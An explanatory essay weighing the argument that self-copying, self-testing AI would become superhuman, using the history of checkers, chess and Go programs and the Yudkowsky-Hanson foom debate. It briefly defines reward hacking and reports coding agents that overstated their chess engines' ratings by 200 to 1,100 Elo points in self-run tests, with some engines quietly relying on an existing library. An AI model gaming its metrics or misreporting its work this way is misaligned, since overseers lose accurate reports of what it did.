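# Would an AI that copies, changes and tests itself become superhuman? The argument and its comparison with chess

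## The argument and the terms it uses

Recursive self-improvement is the idea that an AI system could build a better version of itself, which could then build a still better one, and so on until AI surpassed human ability. In the usual account, a system copies itself, changes the copy, tests it, keeps it if it does better than the original, and repeats the process. People who find this plausible often point to chess, where programs overtook the best human players and kept improving.

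A process that runs through those steps is a copy-modify-evaluate loop. It counts as recursive self-improvement only when the improved system carries out the next round, so it may also get better at making improvements. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that some writers apply the term more broadly, to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would cover nearly every technology ever made, while others reserve it for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), "self" means only that the process applies to itself.

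The question is now a practical one for companies that build AI. Anthropic said its model Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development under human supervision, according to a September 2026 Associated Press report that ABC News ran as *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* OpenAI had just announced an automated "research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Elon Musk had said in March 2026 that people were "gradually getting less and less in the loop" in improving xAI's Grok models.

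### The premises

As a list of premises, the argument looks like this:

1. People and programs can copy software exactly.
2. A capable AI system can propose changes to a copy.
3. Someone, or some program, can test the changed copy.
4. Whoever runs the process can keep the copies that do better.
5. They can repeat the round, starting from the best copy so far.
6. In chess, a process like this did not stop at human level.

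The conclusion is that an AI system working on itself in this way would also pass human level, this time in intellectual work in general.

Nobody seriously disputes the first premise. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, lists instant copying and easy editing among an AI system's advantages over human programmers. But it matters which part of the system is copied or edited. A present-day AI system has two parts, the weights and the harness. The weights are the numbers inside a neural network that are set by training. The harness is the ordinary code around the model that controls its prompts, tools, memory and search. Changing the weights requires training, which takes far more computing than reprogramming the harness. Partly for that reason, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, let a coding agent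 rewrite its harness but kept the model inside frozen. A report that an AI "rewrote itself" may mean only that it changed its harness.

The improver is the program or model that proposes the changes. It may be the system being improved, an earlier version of that system, or something else. Its proposals need not be good on average, because one real improvement among fifty bad ideas is enough if it is identified in the next step.

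Most of the difficulty therefore lies in premises 3 and 4. The candidate is the changed version being tested, and the incumbent is the best version so far, which the candidate must beat. The evaluator is whatever scores the candidate, such as a set of tasks, a game result or another model acting as judge. Zitong Yang, a computer scientist who wrote a Stanford dissertation on self-improving AI, thinks current systems fall short at evaluation. "The real gap on the way to autonomous systems is verification," Yang told Schlak (2026) in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, an article for the German magazine *Der Spiegel*. If an AI system cannot judge whether its own product is any good, the loop may stall after the first turn. Schlak's example is Anthropic, whose developers use AI to write more than 80% of their code but still have to check it line by line.

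Premise 5 is true but weak. Knowing that another round can be run is not enough to predict how large the next gain will be, and every round uses computing time.

The first five premises describe a procedure, and premise 6 gives evidence from one field about where such a procedure leads. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* also uses a game as evidence, for readers who find runaway self-improvement far-fetched. Its example is AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned the board game Go in 2017 without any human games. It learned by self-play, which means training on games against itself or its earlier versions, and within days it could defeat the versions of AlphaGo that had beaten the best human players. AlphaZero, a related program, did the same for chess. But people designed the training procedure in both cases, and the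 programs did not redesign it as they got stronger. The games are therefore evidence about whether a loop can pass human level, but much weaker evidence about whether a system gets better at improving itself.

### Three conclusions

Discussions of the argument often fail to separate three claims: that the loop of copying, changing and testing improves the AI, that the improvements take it past human level, and that they come faster over time. None of these follows from the premises alone.

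The loop yields gains only if the improver sometimes finds a real improvement and the evaluator can identify it. Plenty of ordinary software meets these conditions, but they don't determine how long the gains continue. Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that rewrites other programs to make them run faster. If someone applies it to its own source code, and then applies each improved version to itself, the first pass might make it 20% faster and the second 3%, and after a few more passes it would find no further improvements.

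AI can pass human level only if greater intelligence is possible and some method can reach it. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) argues in *The Singularity* that the step from human-level AI to something more intelligent depends on an "extendible method", one that people can easily improve so that it yields more intelligent systems. Emulating a human brain is not extendible in this sense, because a perfect emulation would be a human-level AI and making an emulation more accurate would not take it beyond that level. Chalmers expects machine learning and artificial evolution to be extendible, since people can usually improve the algorithm or run it for longer.

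The conclusion that AI would go far beyond human level needs a stronger assumption, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. It holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. This could fail through diminishing returns. In Chalmers's illustration, a 10% gain in one generation leads to a 5% gain in the next and 2.5% in the one after. If that halving continues, every generation still improves on the last, but the total gain never reaches 22%. The premises therefore support, at most, the claim that AI would keep improving, not that it would improve without limit.

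"Superhuman" can mean better than the best people at one named task, or better than the best people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A chess program is superhuman only in the first sense. To connect the two senses, Chalmers separates two capacities. Systems that have more of the first are better at making systems that have more of it, and programming ability is a candidate. The second is whatever capacity people care about, such as the ability to do science. An explosion in the first produces an explosion in the second only if the two rise together, and whether they do is a factual question for each pair of capacities.

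The claim that gains speed up is the most demanding of the three. Cunningham and colleagues, who are mostly economists, give a condition for it, assuming that outside inputs such as human labour and computing power stay fixed. Growth accelerates if a 1% rise in the level of a technology raises the rate at which new improvements arrive by more than 1%. If the rate rises by exactly 1%, growth is a steady exponential, and if it rises by less, growth fades. Any of these could happen even if research were fully automated.

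Acceleration can also have causes other than better design. Chalmers distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion and notes that neither implies the other. He quotes a 1996 version of the speed explosion from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky: if computing speed doubles with every two years of researchers' work, and the researchers are themselves programs, then the first doubling takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, by which point speed would have grown without bound (physical limits would stop this first), even if the researchers never became any cleverer. More realistically, *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) observes that progress can accelerate over calendar time even while each further improvement takes more work, for instance because more contributors work in parallel.

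So a rising curve is poor evidence that a system has become better at improving itself. *From Grind to Grasp* uses a more specific criterion called recursive gain. A system shows recursive gain if it helps to build a successor that needs less work for the next improvement of similar size, or gets a bigger improvement out of the same resources. One way to look for this is a swap test, in which the experimenter gives an earlier and a later improver the same starting system and the same budget, then compares the successors they produce.

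None of this has to happen in a fixed order. Chalmers notes that a system well below human level could in principle start the recursive process if it could improve itself.

### From Turing's child machine to testing

The idea of this loop is about as old as the field. Turing (1950) proposed that researchers write a program that simulates a child's mind and then educate it, rather than write one that simulates an adult's. He did not expect the first child machine to be a good one, so the experimenter would teach one machine, see how well it learned, then try another and compare the two. Turing likened this process to evolution, with changes to the machine as the mutations and the experimenter's judgment as natural selection. He hoped it would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that will fix it.

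In that scheme a person is both improver and evaluator, so the loop is not recursive. Turing did illustrate the explosive case, by comparing minds to nuclear piles. A disturbance dies away in a pile below critical size but grows in a larger one. He suggested that most human minds are subcritical, meaning that an idea put to them produces on average less than one idea in reply. He asked whether a machine could be supercritical, and offered the comparison as something "tending to produce belief" rather than as an argument.

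The argument comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he wrote that people could have a good enough machine design an even better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. The better-known version is from 1965, and Chalmers quotes it in full. In it, Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

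Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. His definition implies that the machine could out-design people, but not that each new design would bring as large a gain as the last. Cunningham and colleagues cite this passage as a case where diminishing returns or a bottleneck could prevent the explosion. Good's machine is also superhuman at everything before the process begins, whereas the copy-modify-evaluate argument is supposed to explain how a system reaches that level. Yudkowsky's later idea of a "seed AI" is closer to that argument. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits him with defining recursive self-improvement as the kind that expands a system's capacity to improve, rather than its performance on some task.

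Good left open how a machine would know that a change to itself was an improvement. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed requiring a proof. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a theoretical program, the Gödel machine, that runs two routines. One interacts with the outside world and collects rewards. The other searches for proofs about the program itself, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the environment, the program's own code and its utility, typically the expected sum of all future rewards. When the search finds a proof that switching to some particular new code right now yields higher utility than keeping the current code, the machine switches. The new code may replace everything, including the proof searcher. Because keeping the current code includes the option of searching for something better, the proof also shows that switching now is better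 than waiting.

Schmidhuber preferred proof for practical reasons. His earlier success-story algorithm used tests. It let a learner modify itself and undid the modifications that had not led to faster reward. But in a task that lasts a lifetime, fully testing one way of behaving takes the whole lifetime, so a proof, where one exists, is much quicker.

It is seldom possible to find such a proof. Schmidhuber says the machine must ignore every improvement that it cannot prove, whether because its axioms are too weak or because it runs out of time and space. For systems built on large language models, that rules out nearly all improvements. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that gets an extra tool, such as one that runs tests. Even a tool that seems obviously useful may help in one setup and confuse the agent in another, because its effect depends on how the model was trained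 and on the task. No one has axioms from which to derive that effect, but anyone can run the agent with and without the tool and compare the results. Zhang and colleagues test changes this way, following the example of evolution, in which mutations aren't approved in advance either.

Testing changes instead of proving them useful made the loop possible to build, but it gave up the guarantee. Unlike a proof, which applies to everything its axioms cover, a test covers only the tasks in it, and a candidate can pass by luck. Zhang and colleagues also have to assume that a better score on coding tasks indicates a better ability to modify code, including the agent's own. A Gödel machine doesn't need this assumption because its proofs are about the utility itself.

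### Scores and ratings

When testing replaces proof, much depends on the metric, the number the evaluator uses to compare candidates. A candidate can raise that number without doing better at what it was meant to measure, which is called reward hacking. A candidate can also score well because it happens to suit the particular tasks used to decide which changes to keep. To guard against this second problem, experimenters usually set aside held-out tasks, which they use only to check the result.

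Chess has an unusually good metric in the Elo rating, a scale on which only the differences between players have meaning. If one player's rating is *d* points above another's, the formula for the higher-rated player's expected score per game, where a win counts 1 and a draw one half, is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A player rated 100 points higher than an opponent should take about 64% of the points in their games, since 1/(1 + 10^(−0.25)) ≈ 0.64. People and programs can play each other, so they share one rating scale, and "superhuman at chess" can be defined exactly as having a rating above the best human player's.

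Even with a metric as good as Elo, whether progress is speeding up depends on the scale used. Chalmers remarks that if the argument for an intelligence explosion works on one measure of intelligence, there is almost certainly a rescaled measure on which it fails. In Elo, a player with a 100-point rating lead scores about 1.78 points for every point the opponent scores, and each further 100 rating points multiplies that ratio by 1.78 again. A program that gains 100 rating points a year is therefore improving at a constant pace by its rating, but exponentially by the ratio of points won to points lost against a fixed opponent.

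## How programs came to beat people at board games

The comparison with chess suggests that game programs reached and then passed human level by copying, changing and testing themselves. An early checkers program learned in roughly this way in the 1950s, but it did not reach master level. Engineers built the chess program that beat the world champion in 1997. The self-taught programs of 2017 improved by playing against themselves, but they relied very little on trying variants and keeping the winners. The programs differed in what changed, what tested the changes, and who or what designed them.

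### Samuel's checkers program

Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, described a program for the IBM 704 computer that learned to play checkers (draughts). It looked a few moves ahead, scored the resulting positions, and worked backwards from them, assuming each side would choose its best move. Each score was a weighted sum of terms. One compared the two sides' pieces, and the rest measured features of the position that might matter.

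This scoring formula was the part that changed. It used 16 terms at a time from a list of 38, and the program adjusted both the selection and the weights. Samuel supplied the list because he had found no satisfactory way for the program to invent terms. He also prevented the program from changing the term for piece advantage, since that term defined the task. He pointed out that if its sign were reversed, the program could only learn to get better and better at "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose.

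During training the program acted as two players, Alpha and Beta. Beta kept one formula for a whole game, while Alpha changed its formula as it played. Samuel needed a standard for correcting Alpha's formula, but the only measure of a position was the formula he wanted to improve. He therefore used scores found by looking ahead as the standard. A score worked back from positions several moves later is usually more accurate than a direct score of the current position, even when the same formula produces both.

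Alpha compared the direct score it had given a position with the score it got a move later by looking ahead. If the later score was higher, the formula had scored the position too low, and the terms that had counted in Alpha's favour needed more weight, while a lower score meant they needed less. Alpha kept a running record of how well each term agreed with these errors and set the weights from it. A term that repeatedly had the weakest record went to the back of the reserve list, and the next term on the list replaced it.

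The result of the game was a separate test. If Alpha won, or was ahead when the program stopped the game, Beta took over Alpha's formula. If Beta won, Alpha got a black mark, and after a set number of these, usually three, the program set the weight of Alpha's leading term to zero. Samuel thought of learning as a search for the highest point in a landscape with many lower peaks, and he used this reset, which he called "drastic and arbitrary", to get Alpha off a lower peak.

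This is close to a copy-modify-evaluate loop, with Alpha as the candidate and Beta as the incumbent. It worked, but not smoothly. In the first series of 28 games, Alpha won 16 and lost 12. It played extremely poorly in the first seven games, but by the third group of seven some fairly good amateurs found it "tricky but beatable". Alpha then lost five of the last seven games, though this may not mean it had got worse, because Beta had been improving too.

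Samuel then changed the learning procedure. Among other things, he introduced new terms a quarter as often, and he required Alpha to win a majority of games before Beta copied its formula, so that one lucky win would not be enough. In the first 28 games of the next series, Alpha won 18, lost 4 and drew 6. Samuel warned against comparing the two sets of figures, partly because a programming error had stopped Beta from copying Alpha's formula for part of the second series. Alpha could keep learning during that time because its corrections after each move did not depend on the copying.

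Samuel estimated that the program became a better-than-average player. In 8 or 10 hours of machine time, it could learn to beat the person who wrote it. But after 28 games it still had not learned to win a standard ending with two kings against one. Samuel expected further improvement to become harder as learning went on. Eight years later, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* reported that new techniques had greatly improved the program, but it still could not outplay checkers masters.

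### Deep Blue

IBM's Deep Blue supercomputer beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, in 1997. Its improvements came from its engineers rather than from self-modification. Hsu (1999) recalls in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* that one of his original goals for Deep Thought, Deep Blue's predecessor, was to see what would happen if a chess machine in the same class as the earlier Belle ran about a thousand times faster. IBM Research spent three years designing a new chess chip for the version that first played Kasparov, in 1996, and then made major revisions to the chip for the rematch, in which Deep Blue used 480 of them.

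Speed mattered because of how chess programs chose their moves. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a design that Deep Blue shared with later programs. People wrote down features of a position, such as the value of the pieces, the pawn structure and the safety of the king, and gave each a weight. The program then searched an enormous tree of continuations using alpha-beta, a method that skips any line of play it can prove to be worse than an alternative already found. A faster machine can search further ahead in the same time.

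People designed the changes to Deep Blue and decided which to keep. The same was largely true over the next two decades, as chess programs moved steadily further beyond human level. By 2016 the champion program was Stockfish, whose contributors propose changes and test them in public over many games. That process resembles the loop in the argument, except that people make the improvements, and it began well after a program had beaten the world champion. The first superhuman chess program is evidence that a machine can surpass the best people at a hard intellectual task, but not that it can do so by improving itself.

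### AlphaGo Zero: learning from its own search

Handwritten knowledge did not work nearly as well in Go. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, no one found successful rules of thumb for the game, so programs had to learn them. DeepMind's first AlphaGo programs learned from human experts' moves and then from self-play. One version, AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

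Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues stopped using human games when they trained AlphaGo Zero, which they describe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. They gave the program only the rules and trained it by self-play, starting from random weights. Its neural network and search procedure improved each other.

The network takes a position and produces two outputs. One is a list of probabilities, *p*, with an entry for every possible move. The other is a single number, *v*, between −1 and +1, which estimates who will win. At each turn the program could simply play the move with the highest probability, but it first runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which works as follows:

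1. Starting from the current position, the program follows a path through the positions it has already examined. At each one it picks the move with the highest value of *Q* + *U*. *Q* is the average of the network's estimates for the positions reached through that move so far. *U* is a bonus that is larger for moves to which the network gave a high probability, and shrinks as the search visits a move more often.
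2. On reaching a position that it has not examined before, the program runs the network once to get *p* and *v* for it.
3. It adds the new *v* to the averages for all the moves on the path, and adds one to their visit counts.
4. After 1,600 of these simulations, it converts the visit counts for the moves available in the current position into a new list of probabilities, *π*.

The bonus for a move *a* is

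U(a) = c × P(a) × √(total visits to all moves) / (1 + visits to a)

where *P*(*a*) is the network's original probability for the move and *c* is a constant that sets how widely the search explores.

Suppose the network gives a capture 60% and a quiet move 5%. The search first looks mostly at the capture. If the network rates the positions that follow as bad for the player, the capture's average falls, its bonus shrinks as visits add up, and later simulations turn to other moves. The quiet move may end up with the most visits. So *π* usually favors better moves than *p*, even though the network that produced *p* also supplied every estimate in the search. Samuel found the same advantage in looking ahead, because an estimate based on later positions tends to correct the initial one.

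The search makes the program much stronger. After the longest training run, Silver and colleagues rated the network at 3,055 Elo without search and 5,185 with it.

### How AlphaGo Zero's network learned

Training turns the better choices found by search into better first impressions. AlphaGo Zero played games against itself, using search for every move, and stored three things for each position: the position itself, the search probabilities *π*, and the eventual result *z*, which was +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Training then adjusted the network's weights, written *θ*, to reduce a number called the loss:

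loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first part penalises wrong predictions of the winner. If the network estimates +0.2 and the player loses, this part is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44. With an estimate of −0.5, it would be 0.25.

The second part, a sum over all moves, is smallest when the network's probabilities match those from the search. Suppose a position has just two moves, and the search gives them 80% and 20%. If the network gives each move 50%, this part is about 0.69. It falls to 0.50 if the network also gives 80% and 20%, and rises to 0.93 if the network overshoots to 99% and 1%. The third part discourages large weights, to keep the network from fitting the games in its training data too closely. Its *c* is a small constant unrelated to the one in the search.

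Each adjustment brings the network's first guesses a little closer to what the search would have found. The search then starts from better guesses and finds still better moves, which become the network's next targets. The rules of Go keep the process tied to real results because they determine who won each finished game and each simulation that reaches the end of a game.

AlphaGo Zero included a contest between versions. After every 1,000 training steps, the newest network played 400 games against the network that was generating the self-play games. If the new network won more than 55% of them, it replaced the old one and generated the next self-play games, in batches of 25,000. Silver and colleagues set the threshold above 50% "to avoid selecting on noise alone", though a network that was no better than the old one could still pass by luck.

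This gate did less than the selection step in the argument. It determined which network would play the training games, but it did not produce the changes, and training continued from the latest weights whether or not the candidate had passed.

AlphaGo Zero's first full training run took about three days and needed no human intervention. The program played 4.9 million games against itself, and training used 64 graphics processors (GPUs) for 700,000 steps, each on 2,048 positions. At one candidate per 1,000 steps, that makes about 700 candidates. After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. After 72 hours, it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0, running on 4 of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), chips made for neural networks, while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

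A second run with a larger network lasted about 40 days and 29 million games. The resulting program beat AlphaGo Master, which had won 60–0 against top professionals online, by 89 games to 11. AlphaGo Zero was superhuman at Go, although the evidence is indirect because it beat programs that had beaten the best people. When the researchers calculated the Elo ratings, they included the games against Lee Sedol and Fan Hui, the European champion, because self-play bias would otherwise have made the ratings unrealistically high.

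AlphaGo Zero's developers also tested whether learning from human games would have worked better. A network with the same architecture, trained to predict expert moves, was stronger at first and remained better at predicting what professionals would play. But the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours. AlphaGo Zero's training target improved along with its own search, instead of staying at human level as it does for a system that learns to match human choices.

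### AlphaZero: continuous updating without the gate

AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, with a separate network for each game. For the question of self-improvement, the main difference was that a new version didn't have to beat an earlier one before it was used. Silver and colleagues kept one network per game, updated it continually, and always used the latest weights to play the next games. They measured the program's rating during training, but the rating didn't affect what it learned.

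AlphaZero trained on chess for about nine hours, playing 44 million games with 800 simulations per move. It passed Stockfish's rating after four hours. Training took 700,000 steps, as in AlphaGo Zero's first run, but each step used 4,096 positions. The run used 5,000 first-generation TPUs to play the games and a smaller number of second-generation TPUs to train the network (64 according to the 2017 preprint, 16 according to the version published in *Science* in 2018).

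In the preprint's 100-game match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. Its score of 64% corresponds to a lead of 100 Elo points. Each side had exactly one minute per move, and Stockfish had 64 processor threads but only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already examined.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported a longer match under different conditions in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. Each program had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as in the championship it had won. AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew 839. Its score of about 57% is equivalent to a lead of about 50 rating points. Draws are so common in top-level chess that they shrink rating gaps, so this figure probably understates AlphaZero's advantage. AlphaZero also won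 matches against a newer version of Stockfish and against one with a strong library of opening moves.

AlphaZero beat Stockfish while examining about 60,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. The two ran on different kinds of hardware, so these figures don't compare their computing power, but they do show how different AlphaZero's strength was from Deep Blue's. AlphaZero's network had learned which moves deserved attention, which made up for searching a thousand times more slowly.

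AlphaZero, which had no gate, won 61% of its Go games against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for the same number of steps, so dropping the gate evidently did no great harm. But the comparison doesn't isolate the gate's effect, because AlphaZero also used twice as many positions per training step and did without the rotated and reflected boards that had given AlphaGo Zero eight times as much data.

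*Learning to Play* credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that a game-playing method could be both general and strong. Its generality was limited because it needed the complete rules of each game to search. Writers disagree about how much AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero reveal about AI outside games.

### The training signal and the fixed procedure

DeepMind's plain-language article *AlphaZero shedding new light on chess shogi and Go* calls the learning process "trial and error". That is a fair description of how the program chose moves during self-play, since it sometimes passed over the move its search ranked highest and added random noise so that any move might be tried. But it doesn't describe the changes to the network well, because the training algorithm calculated which direction of change in each weight would reduce the loss, then moved all the weights slightly in those directions.

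Learning from errors is much more efficient than testing random changes. The smaller AlphaGo Zero network had more than 22 million weights, based on the layer sizes that Silver and colleagues give. Someone who changed them at random and ran a 400-game match after each change would get only a pass or fail per match, and couldn't tell which weights were responsible. A single training position in Go supplies a target probability for each of 362 possible moves, as well as the winner of the game, and the loss turns those targets into a correction for every weight. Samuel's program did this more crudely, using Alpha's errors after each move to determine which terms to strengthen.

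AlphaGo Zero needed a way to tell better moves from worse ones in almost every position, and its search provided one. AlphaZero surpassed the best people and the best existing programs without ever selecting among versions of itself. How quickly these programs improved is therefore poor evidence for how quickly a system could improve by proposing changes and testing whether they help.

AlphaGo Zero's training was partly recursive. Each improved network guided the search and played the games from which the next one learned, so the system got better at producing its own training data. But the researchers had fixed the search algorithm, the loss and the layout of the network before a run began, and the size of the training steps followed a set schedule. AlphaGo Zero could not use what it learned about Go to add a layer to its network or replace its loss with a better one.

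Changes of that kind mattered a great deal, and people made them. Silver and colleagues compared AlphaGo Zero's network with the older AlphaGo Lee design by training both, along with two intermediate designs, on the same set of games. A newer type of layer improved the rating by more than 600 Elo points. Combining the separate networks for choosing moves and predicting winners into one added roughly another 600. The successive versions of AlphaGo show the same pattern:

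| Program | Elo rating | Hardware in play | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 | 176 GPUs | Starting point: human games, then self-play |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | 48 TPUs | Larger networks; several rounds of learning to predict winners from AlphaGo's own games |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | 4 TPUs | New network design and training algorithm, still starting from human games |
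| AlphaGo Zero (40 days) | 5,185 | 4 TPUs | No human games or handwritten Go features |

The closest thing to an exception is the tuning of AlphaGo Zero's search. An automatic method chose the search settings using a network from a preliminary run, then chose them again for the 40-day run using the network from the three-day run. So one trained system helped configure its successor's training. But the researchers set up this tuning between runs, it covered only a few numerical settings, and AlphaZero later reused the same settings for all three games.

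AlphaZero's learning didn't obviously accelerate in chess either. The program went from random play to Stockfish's rating in four hours, and after five more hours of training it led Stockfish by only about 50 to 100 rating points in their matches. Because the rating scale is compressed, this doesn't prove that learning had slowed, but there is no sign that a stronger network learned faster.

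## What the chess comparison shows about AI in general

People who work on AI still reason from chess. ChessBase's *Hassabis on chess and AI* (2026) presents a video in which Demis Hassabis, who heads Google's AI research, describes how AI handled the game and explains the worry that AI could go rogue. The comparison can support at least three claims: human skill is not a natural limit, a system can pass people without copying them, and it can pass them quickly. The evidence for the first claim is much better than for the third.

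### Three claims in one comparison

Chess programs showed that the best human players were not close to the best possible chess, though it was reasonable to think they were before programs beat the world champion. The same has turned out to be true of other games. *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* (Zewe, 2026) reported that an AI system had beaten human experts at Stratego, a board wargame in which players cannot see the identities of the enemy's pieces. The system, Ataraxos, won 15 games, lost one and drew four against the four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer, according to Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026).

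How far a machine can surpass people depends on the task. A careful child can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no machine can do better. Chess therefore can't prove that machines could surpass people at other tasks, such as designing AI systems. But hardly anyone thinks today's AI designs are the best possible, so the case that machines could improve on them doesn't depend much on chess.

AlphaGo Zero showed that a system can surpass people without copying them, but some later systems have relied on human work. DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II needed human games to get started, as the essay *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* points out, and general-purpose models first learn from an enormous amount of human writing. A system that starts from human work can still go beyond it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says that the model of that name had already helped solve long-standing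 open problems in mathematics.

How quickly programs became superhuman at these games depends on whether one counts the research as well as the training. AlphaGo Zero's first full training run took three days, but it followed years of work on Go programs by the same company. In chess, Deep Blue's victory came nearly half a century after Turing proposed his child machine. The three days show how fast a system can learn once someone has found the right method. A self-improving AI would have to do the research too, so the years are the more relevant figure.

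### What made board games favourable

Four conditions helped programs surpass people at board games: exact rules that a computer can simulate, fast trials that use few resources, an undisputed result, and a single skill to learn. AI research partly meets some of these conditions, but general ability, meaning competence across nearly all intellectual tasks, mostly doesn't meet them.

Exact rules let a program work out what position follows from a move, try the move, and take it back. Both search and self-play depend on this. AI research has a similar advantage because its experiments already run on computers, so researchers can test a new training method directly rather than in a simulation. But they can't work out from rules what a network will be able to do after training, so they have to train it to find out. Much other work has no simulator at all. For example, nobody can compute from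 rules how a patient will respond to a new drug. Ataraxos, which plays Stratego, used a second neural network to estimate which pieces the opponent was hiding. This shows that a program can cope with missing information, but the rules of Stratego are as exact as those of chess.

A trial in a board game takes very little computing power, and a program can run many of them quickly. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days, or about 19 a second. Changing a small program and testing it can also be quick, but changing how a large network trains takes far more time and computing power. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports that the latest networks of KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, had taken more than 15,000 GPU-days to train, which is over 40 years on a single GPU. KataGo is modest by the standards of general-purpose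 models. Comparing two training methods at full scale would take two such runs and yield one result. Researchers can use much smaller runs instead, provided that what works in a small run also works in a large one.

A finished chess game has an undisputed result. So do some tests in AI research, such as measuring how fast a program runs, but general ability has no agreed metric. Even when each result is undisputed, the overall score can be wrong if the system under test does the measuring. Acher and Jézéquel (*Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?*, 2026) asked coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI to write chess engines, the programs that play chess, in 17 programming languages. The agents arranged their own test matches and estimated their engines' ratings. Their estimates were 200 to 1,100 Elo points higher than the ratings the engines achieved against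 a fixed set of opponents, because the agents had played too few games and given the engines too little time per move to search reliably. The agents used the same estimates to decide whether a change had helped and when to stop. A few engines also relied on an existing chess library, which nobody could tell from the game results.

Perhaps the condition that matters most for the wider argument is that chess is a single skill, so a program that plays better chess is a better program. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares models on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Its mathematics score of 170 was a record, but in software engineering it scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167. A loop that kept whichever model had the higher mathematics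 score would have kept GPT-6 Astra, the weaker of the two at software engineering. AI research needs programming, mathematics and judgment about which experiments to run, and a change can make a model better at one of these and worse at another.

The comparison with chess is therefore strongest for narrow engineering tasks with automatic tests, such as making a piece of code run faster, and weakest for general ability.

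### The 2017 exchange over AlphaGo Zero

Some people disagree that these conditions limit what we can learn from Go. Since 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had been debating whether a single AI could "foom", or improve so quickly that it leaves the rest of the world behind. When DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero in October 2017, Yudkowsky took it as evidence for his view that one could.

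Yudkowsky's argument appears in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). As Yudkowsky understood him, Hanson expected capable AI to depend on a large stock of accumulated human knowledge and on specialised components from many companies, both of which would slow any one project. AlphaGo Zero discarded centuries of human knowledge about Go and played better for it. Its design was simpler than its predecessors', and it came from a single laboratory. Yudkowsky also stressed how fast Go programs had improved. In two years, they went from never coming close to beating a professional to being far out of human reach. He had based most of his case for a foom on self-improvement, but these programs made the kind of jump he had in mind without redesigning themselves.

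Yudkowsky conceded that AlphaGo was not a general AI and that Go is a closed system that allows self-play. A defender of slow progress could answer that the real world contains many facts that are hard to learn quickly. He thought that anyone who relied on this answer should write it down as an assumption and watch for evidence against it, because being wrong would be disastrous.

Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple, general tools that were superhuman at narrow jobs. Computers sort lists far better than people do, and linear regression makes better predictions than people in many fields. AlphaGo Zero was one more such tool. He argued that most practical problems call for complicated combinations of simple tools, and that the main difficulty is managing the complexity. He thought people should judge how complex a broadly capable system has to be by looking at such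 systems, and the human brain was arguably the only example. One simple, narrow system was hardly evidence either way. He granted that neither view was easy to disprove.

Hanson had the stronger argument about the evidence. Go met all four of the conditions above, so a simple method's success there was a poor guide to fields that meet none of them. But he also said in his reply what evidence would count, and general-purpose models have since provided some of it.

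*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, written when GPT-4 was new, reviewed the predictions in the original debate and put Hanson slightly ahead. Models like GPT-4 learned from a large fraction of everything people have written, which fits his emphasis on accumulated human knowledge. They also needed a great deal of computing power. Yudkowsky had roughly estimated that a desktop computer from 2008 could run a mind about as smart as a human's, whereas the computing power used to train leading systems doubled about every six months between 2012 and 2020. But one fairly simple type of network turned out to work across many fields. The essay said this would favour Yudkowsky if he had predicted it, but found no clear prediction of it in the debate.

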